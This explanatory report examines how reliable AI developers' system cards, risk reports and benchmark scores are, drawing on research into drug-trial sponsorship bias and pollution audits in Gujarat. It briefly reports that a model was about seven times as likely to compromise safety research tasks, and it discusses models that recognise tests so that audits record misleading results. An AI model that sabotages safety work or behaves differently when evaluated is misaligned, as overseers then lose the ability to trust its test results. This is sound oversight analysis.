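On most standard measures of quality, such as how the researchers randomised patients and whether they kept track of them, the reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Careless research therefore doesn't explain the results. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that the field had no validated way to detect such subtle but systematic biases. A quality checklist covers only the study being read, so it can't show that the company chose a weak rival drug for the comparison, or that it ran a second trial and never published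 it.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

Companies may invest in drugs that already look promising, and their trials may come out well because the drugs are good. The Cochrane comparison can't rule out this innocent explanation.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs paid for by parties with different interests. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes two studies comparing Effexor (generic name venlafaxine) with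 sertraline. Sertraline's maker found the two equally effective and recommended sertraline for its milder side effects, while venlafaxine's makers found venlafaxine significantly more effective.

Publication bias, the tendency to publish good results and withhold bad ones, explained an important part of the gap in Oostrom's data. Observable characteristics of the trials did not explain the gap. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, and by chance five of them favour the drug. If it publishes those five and one of the others, 83% of the published trials favour the drug, even though all six are accurate. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record a trial before running it, may be an effective remedy, since outsiders can then see which trials were never published.

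Companies can also get a favourable answer by choosing the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. These comparisons could not show that a competitor's product was better. In other research the paper cites, 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and only 10% looked at highly processed food. An AI developer makes similar choices when it decides which competitors to put in a benchmark table and which dangerous skills to test for.

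### How large and how general the effect is

Estimates of the effect vary with the method. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded studies. Part of the difference from the Cochrane figure of 1.27 arises because the Cochrane figure compares probabilities rather than odds. If half of independent studies are favourable, quadrupling the odds raises the share to 80%, while multiplying the probability by 1.27 raises it to 64%.

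The 2017 edition is still Cochrane's current one, though Lundh has since joined a larger project on the same question. In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn that earlier studies of sponsorship are often at risk of reporting bias and confounding (some other difference between commercially funded and independent trials may explain the gap in their results). *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives the project's preliminary estimate from 2022, which suggests a fairly modest exaggeration. If a treatment cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20% in independent trials, it would appear to cut them by 28% in commercially funded ones. This estimate used only about a fifth of the trials in the project's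 database.

Outside drug research the results are more mixed. In nutrition, the link between industry funding and favourable results is strong. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the other 19. In surgery, however, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts five studies that found a link with sponsorship and six that did not. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

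Sponsored research would still have some value even if it were consistently biased by as much as the Cochrane review found. In an invented example, half of new drugs are better than their rivals. Independent trials favour the new drug 80% of the time when it is better and 20% of the time when it is not, so a favourable result raises the probability that it is better from 50% to 80%. Sponsored trials favour it 87% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is not, which makes favourable results 1.27 times as common as in independent trials, the same ratio as in the review. A favourable sponsored result still raises the probability from 50% to 69%, so a reader should give it less weight than an independent result but not ignore it.

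### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

When a company's own research is suspect, one remedy is an outside audit. Gujarat tried this in 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an independent firm. The rules required the state regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

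Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
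| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the readings | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them without warning |

The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors ordinarily charged less, so many were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

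To find out, the researchers had the engineering colleges visit a sample of plants under the old system too, late in the second year. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, and the auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings. Pollution varies from day to day, so honest readings could differ, but the differences should then fall in both directions. They mostly favoured the plants. For suspended particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so auditors apparently wrote down a number just inside the limit because it was cheaper than measuring, even when an accurate reading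 would have made the plant look better.

Across all pollutants, the ordinary audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements did. Under the experimental system, the gap shrank to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central fund was paying. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. An analyst who assigns an outside tester a letter grade for reliability should therefore be ready to give the same tester a different grade under a different contract.

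Plants in the experimental group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely ordered closures or cut off utilities for small violations, but did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

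Plants in the experiment had worse audit reports than the other group, with the share of readings marked compliant 15 percentage points lower, although their actual pollution was falling. Anyone who had compared the two groups by these reports would have ranked them in the wrong order. A developer that accepts a stricter outside test may likewise look worse on paper than a competitor with a lenient one.

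Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With higher fees alone, auditors could simply pocket the money, and with repeat checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an audit firm get rehired. As evidence of a similar problem in finance, they cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake.

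### What does not carry over to AI

In Gujarat, a legal duty to have an outside audit, like the one Illinois has created for AI developers, was not enough to produce honest reports. How auditors were chosen, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work mattered a great deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws similar conclusions for AI, recommending rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, alternatives to payment by the audited company and a separate body to oversee auditors. It reports that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

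However, the numbers from these fields do not apply to AI developers. The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 cannot be used to correct claims in system cards, because it comes from a field where thousands of independently funded studies exist for comparison. Companies in that field also nearly always want the same answer, whereas an AI developer may sometimes gain by exaggerating how dangerous its model is.

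The Gujarat method depended on an agreed way to measure pollution. The law set a limit in milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers used the same procedures at the same outlet. AI has no comparable standard for most dangerous abilities. Two competent teams may use different harnesses or elicitation methods, so a mismatch between their results is much weaker evidence that one of them was dishonest. Paying testers for accuracy would also be difficult, because without an agreed right answer, the bonus might reward them for guessing what the checkers would find.

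Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with between 34 and 42 firms working in the sample each year, and the engineering colleges that checked them never audited the same class of plant. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, so random assignment would change little, and a tester might have to check the work of a group it hoped to collaborate with soon. Frequent rotation could also waste effort if each new team has to learn a developer's systems from scratch. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

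The last difference is that an AI model may recognise a test from the task itself, so hiding the date from its developer would not be enough. Unannounced repeat checks helped in Gujarat because the plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters or turn down a boiler that day. If a model recognises both the audit and the repeat check, the auditor and the checker could record the same misleading result, and their agreement would add much less confidence than it did in Gujarat.

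## What system cards and risk reports contain and leave out

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's reading because they knew which chimney to measure and which method to use. Anyone who wants to repeat an AI developer's test needs the same sort of detail, and would usually look for it in the system card. Several groups of researchers have used checklists to see which details developers' documents include.

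The cards differ greatly in coverage. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests of software engineering, safeguards and honesty, the dangerous-capability tests that company policy requires, and an investigation of sabotage and evaluation awareness. It also includes a report on the model's welfare. Other developers publish far less. A table from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), compares what seven developers had disclosed by July 2025. For chemical and biological risks, it lists more than ten tests across 16 pages of the card for Claude Opus 4, and none for DeepSeek's R1.

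### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

The closest reading so far is Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* It checks the cards for three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) against STREAM, a reporting standard that the three researchers had helped to write. STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so no more than about 23 apply to any one test. The items include the number of questions, how the developer marked the answers, which safeguards were active and how well human experts do on the same test.

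A card could satisfy an item, partly satisfy it or fail it. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one researcher did the first grading of the Gemini card. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing.

OpenAI's card at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 items that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological risk questions. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card. The three companies' cards had different gaps and together at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 items, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. No card satisfied the remaining seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation,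 or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Two of the cards show how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI had used a version with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figure was accurate, and its card stated the question format. But a reader would have come away believing that the newer model was no better at this work. (SecureBio published its recommendation after the card appeared, so OpenAI could not have followed it.)

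Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published research, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

These gaps don't make the three companies less reliable than their competitors. Reed and colleagues picked some of the most detailed cards available and passed over companies that had published too little to compare. A company that kept its biological tests secret would have had no failures in this study. STREAM came out after the cards, so the low marks are not evidence that anyone broke a rule. The researchers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

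### From a test result to a judgement of safety

A system card can describe every test fully without explaining why the results mean the model is safe to release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the cards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lacked this explanation.

One of Stein-Perlman's examples is o3. OpenAI judged that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be useful, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results looked more like evidence for a dangerous ability than against one. OpenAI did not explain why it read them differently or what score would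 have changed its mind.

He also accused the companies of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts.

Readers who replied to him disagreed about what the results meant. One defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests are short and self-contained while real projects require a long memory and learning along the way, so a model could beat experts on a test and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. Another, by contrast, claimed to have used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws, which would mean that low scores on hacking tests reflected poor elicitation. A third asked who decides what counts as a good test.

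The first reply may well be correct, but it is a reader's guess at the company's argument. If a developer believes that its tests overstate the danger, it can say so in the card and give evidence that outsiders can examine. Reed and colleagues studied the 2025 cards more systematically and reached a similar view, though they were more sympathetic to the companies. They accept that testing is a young science and that a developer may reasonably weigh all the evidence together without a rigid cut-off. They suggest that developers publish in advance a non-binding list of results that would raise their estimate of the risk.

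Anthropic's 2026 cards explain somewhat more. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the model's help to people who otherwise could not make chemical or biological weapons as "limited", and said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can see which evidence led the company to change its rating, but they can't work out from words like "low" how much more evidence would change it again, or whether another developer would use the same word.

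Risk reports are supposed to set out this reasoning at length. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to minimize redactions and to give outside reviewers a private version. Yet *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper that calls on a leading AI conference to demand better documentation, notes that key sections of the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview remain redacted. The report's ability tests also rely substantially on internal methods. The paper credits Anthropic for running one test on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that it could be repeated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has rated individual claims after seeing internal evidence that is not available to readers of the public version.

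### What safety frameworks commit developers to

A developer could use its safety framework, the policy that sets out how it will measure and respond to catastrophic risks, to state beforehand what would count as too dangerous. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

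| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of each criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

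The last row shows the score of a hypothetical company that copied the strongest passage on each criterion from the 12 frameworks. The real scores look very low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so comparing them with the last row is fairer to the companies.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable definitions. The researchers also gave less credit to a company that "may consider" a step than to one that commits to it. A company that says only that it may consider a step can skip it without breaking its commitment, so vague wording makes a framework much less useful for judging the company later. It also lowers a large developer's risk of a fine under California's SB 53.

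Stelling and colleagues rated what the frameworks promise, not whether the promised procedures are good or whether the companies follow them. A careless company with a detailed document would therefore outscore a careful one with a short document. The ranking also depends on which evidence is counted. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counts a wider range of safety work. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

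### Bad news in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One recent critique deals mainly with how a system card presents its results. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Michael Riegler led the work with five colleagues. They did not test the models, and their summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives judgements in words without scoring each item.

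They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal harnesses or private evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Cards from OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test material in the training data), but it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination it used to give.

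The sharpest criticism, from Simula, is that Anthropic quietly reported worsened safety results beneath a reassuring headline. In a UK AI Security Institute test included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model had become worse at handling self-harm.

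Anthropic's text partly supports the charge. Anthropic's launch post described the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and the paragraph on alignment doesn't mention the institute's result. Both findings could be accurate, since Anthropic was summarising many kinds of behaviour and the institute had tested one. The charge is weaker on self-harm. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic admitted to "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said changes to the chatbot's standing instructions had largely dealt with them.

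A ratio like "seven times" is hard to weigh without the underlying rates, because it could describe a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.1% to 0.7%. Simula found comparable regressions in the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including one in which a small drop in score may correspond to a large ratio. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that the new model scored 96.3% for resisting prompt injection, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI didn't explain exactly what it was measuring. He also doubts that a realistic test would have produced 99.8%, and GPT-5.2 had scored only 97.1%, so GPT-5.4's score may be the outlier.

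Comparing an old card with a new one can also mislead readers who are looking for regressions. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. An outside laboratory that tested the public model on such tasks could have underestimated it and wrongly concluded that Anthropic had inflated its scores.

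Most of these criticisms rest on results that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish. A developer that left out the institute's finding would have avoided the criticism of its headline, but its card would have been worse. In August 2026 Simula concluded that organisations should not treat any company's system card as independent assurance of safety.

### Counting the claims that outsiders can check

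Two papers at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, examine individual claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. It found 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and about 42% in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

These figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and describe it, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs its own tests on many companies' models. Few of these documents resemble a frontier system card, and the HELM reports aren't developers' documents. Mahule is the paper's only author, and the interval around the main figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts for chance in which claims were sampled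 but not for the possibility that another reader would have graded them differently.

*From Claim to Check* uses documents closer to system cards and risk reports, but its sample is much smaller, with 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury, also a sole author, used a six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the developer had released with it. About 13 claims (21%) passed. With a sample this small, a standard confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 33%. Claims usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or outsiders lacked access to what the tester had used.

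Neither paper found the remaining claims false, and all 412 of Mahule's claims and all 61 of Chaudhury's could in principle be true. On the Admiralty scale, a claim that nobody can check may still be graded 2, but a 1 requires independent confirmation. An analyst can therefore use a checklist to see where confirmation is possible and where the grade will have to rest on the developer's motive and track record.

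### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored the openness of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to how people use the finished model. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the team gathered the information itself, with AI agents helping to search and people reviewing the results.

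IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies usually published their test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score might come from memorization.

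The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic also did not submit its own report in 2025, and companies that prepare their own tend to score higher. Among developers in both editions, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, though the change of indicators affects these figures too. Companies did withdraw some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

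Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores Anthropic strictly, item by item. Anthropic got a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It got none for describing how it filters training data, because it introduced its methods with "including", which left open whether there were others. It also got none for the size of its training data, which it considers a trade secret. Under the rules, a company can earn the point on how data workers are treated by disclosing that it doesn't know.

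That rule is sensible in an index of transparency, but it means that a high total is not a sign of good conduct or truthful claims. Many of the indicators, such as those on water use and the company's organisation chart, have no bearing on whether a test score is right. An analyst will learn more from the few indicators on reproducibility, test overlap and outside testing than from the total. Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were rewards for people who report faults and the policy on keeping and deleting data.

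### Reporting formats, and the problem of accuracy

Better reporting forms would close some of these gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.86, but information about testers' access scored only 0.35, and information about how they were chosen and paid scored 0.15.

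Seventeen of the 20 reports had no information on that last point, including all those by METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Judging by the Gujarat experiment, this information may be among the most useful facts about an outside test. Here, too, the scores measure only how thoroughly people reported, so a team that said nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, would get full marks for review.

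A completed disclosure form also doesn't prove that its answers are true, so *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) treats disclosure and accuracy as separate problems. An inspector can check a food label against the food, though this is laborious. A developer's description of its training data is harder to check because the technical methods are still immature and consumer and privacy agencies mostly lack the expertise.

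Evaluation Cards, a public database covering thousands of models, tries to show how much support each published score has. It records whether each result has a full description of its set-up and whether it came from the developer or from someone else. (*EvalCards* (2025), a separate project, proposes a reporting format, partly because developers often publish a benchmark's name and score without explaining what ability it measures.) EvalEval, the group behind the database, reports in *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of their set-up. It treats a blank as "not reported", never as a low score. For one flagship model, 31% of the results came from the developer and 69% from outsiders, but in some categories every result was the developer's own. A developer's score in such a category may be accurate, but nobody has yet published an outside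 measurement to compare it with.

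## Developers' benchmark scores compared with outside measurements

Outsiders have tested many models on the same benchmarks as the developers, and their scores often differ from the developers' scores. Testers make several decisions that can affect the score, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that the developer cheated.

### How two honest scores can differ

A developer may have several versions of a model, including early builds and settings that customers can't buy, so testers first choose which one to test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the company's flagship model of September 2026, ChatGPT may answer slightly differently from the tested versions because its instructions and tools are different.

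The testers then put the model in a harness. For a coding test called FrontierCode, OpenAI added an instruction telling Astra to avoid needless test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says its coding product uses a similar instruction and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. An outsider who left the instruction out could still get a different score. The computing budget also affects the score, because it limits how long the model can think.

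The number of attempts can matter even more. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A reader who knows only the first figure can't calculate the second. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would solve

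1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

of the tasks. The real figure is far lower because Sol tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Two teams may also use different problems from the same benchmark. OpenAI's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The scores OpenAI published for Anthropic's Claude models on BenchCAD, a design benchmark, reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card, so Astra and the Claude models may have run on slightly different versions.

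The same answers can get different scores from different graders. On the healthcare test HealthBench Professional, OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5.4, mark the answers and then adjusted the marks for length. Coding benchmarks usually rely on automatic tests, which can be wrong. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in 2024 by having programmers remove faulty problems from a larger set. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, still had tests that rejected correct solutions.

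The same audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Because faulty tests lower scores, a model that scores well above 84% on SWE-bench Verified may owe part of its score to remembering the answers those tests expect.

OpenAI tried to measure how prior exposure to test material affects cybersecurity scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so prior exposure doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. An outsider who tested Astra only on the new flaws would still have got a score 61 points below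 the one in OpenAI's headline.

### Two disputes from 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 and reported its score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored a little over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day of the demonstration. The news site BusinessGhana reports that many of the academics who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them.

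OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured it at about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested o3 in December, also said the released version was a different model and used less computing power. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap.

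OpenAI's December chart included a lower score for o3 with less computing, which roughly matched Epoch's. So the 25% may well have been accurate, but customers never got a model that could reproduce it. The secrecy of the funding kept readers from asking, when the score came out, whether OpenAI had trained on the questions, though the funding does not show that it did.

The other dispute concerned Meta's Llama 4 and LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on the site. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

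According to BusinessGhana's report from that month, Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its results in this way. Both reports could be accurate, because Meta could have admitted using the other version's scores while denying that this was artificial boosting. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. He had inside knowledge, but he had left Meta by then, so he risked less by admitting this than a serving executive would have.

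The votes for the experimental model were real and LMArena counted them correctly, so checking the advertised rank would have confirmed it. People discovered the problem only when they compared the experimental model with the one they could download.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The effect of a harness is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small turn-based games. A model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many games it solves and how many actions it takes compared with human players.

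ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that this interface handicapped its models. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so Sol kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

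In September ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on games that it does not publish. The second set-up, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the two features that OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
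| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI claims in its launch post that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test is now too easy to measure further progress, and cites the 99.9% score. ARC Prize ran the test itself, so an outsider has confirmed the score, and OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote. ARC Prize also wrote that Astra "clears this bar", although it declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn any skill a person can. But Astra fell 37 points short of a perfect score under the Standard harness, so "saturates" is accurate only with OpenAI's preferred settings.

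OpenAI's comparison with other models is more misleading than its claim about Astra. The table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures. The table also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but TNW reports that the same model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If every model had a helpful harness, Astra's lead might be much smaller.

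For an analyst comparing developers, the Standard harness is fairer because every model gets the same interface. The Adapter score is probably the better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's software with both features switched on. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

The 99.9% is also the best of six scores. In a draft sent to journalists before the launch, OpenAI gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure matches the result at high effort. OpenAI states in its table that its scores are the maximum at any effort, so the change followed its own rule. Choosing the best score added only 1.3 points here, but it could add more on a less stable test. If six runs all had a true score of 50% and a typical random error of 3 points, the best of them would average nearly 54%.

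### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. The company said it could not disclose why, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes false statements on an internal OpenAI test, had fallen from 4.2% to 2%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Not all the changes favoured Astra. Sol's score on the new ExploitBench test doubled to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional.

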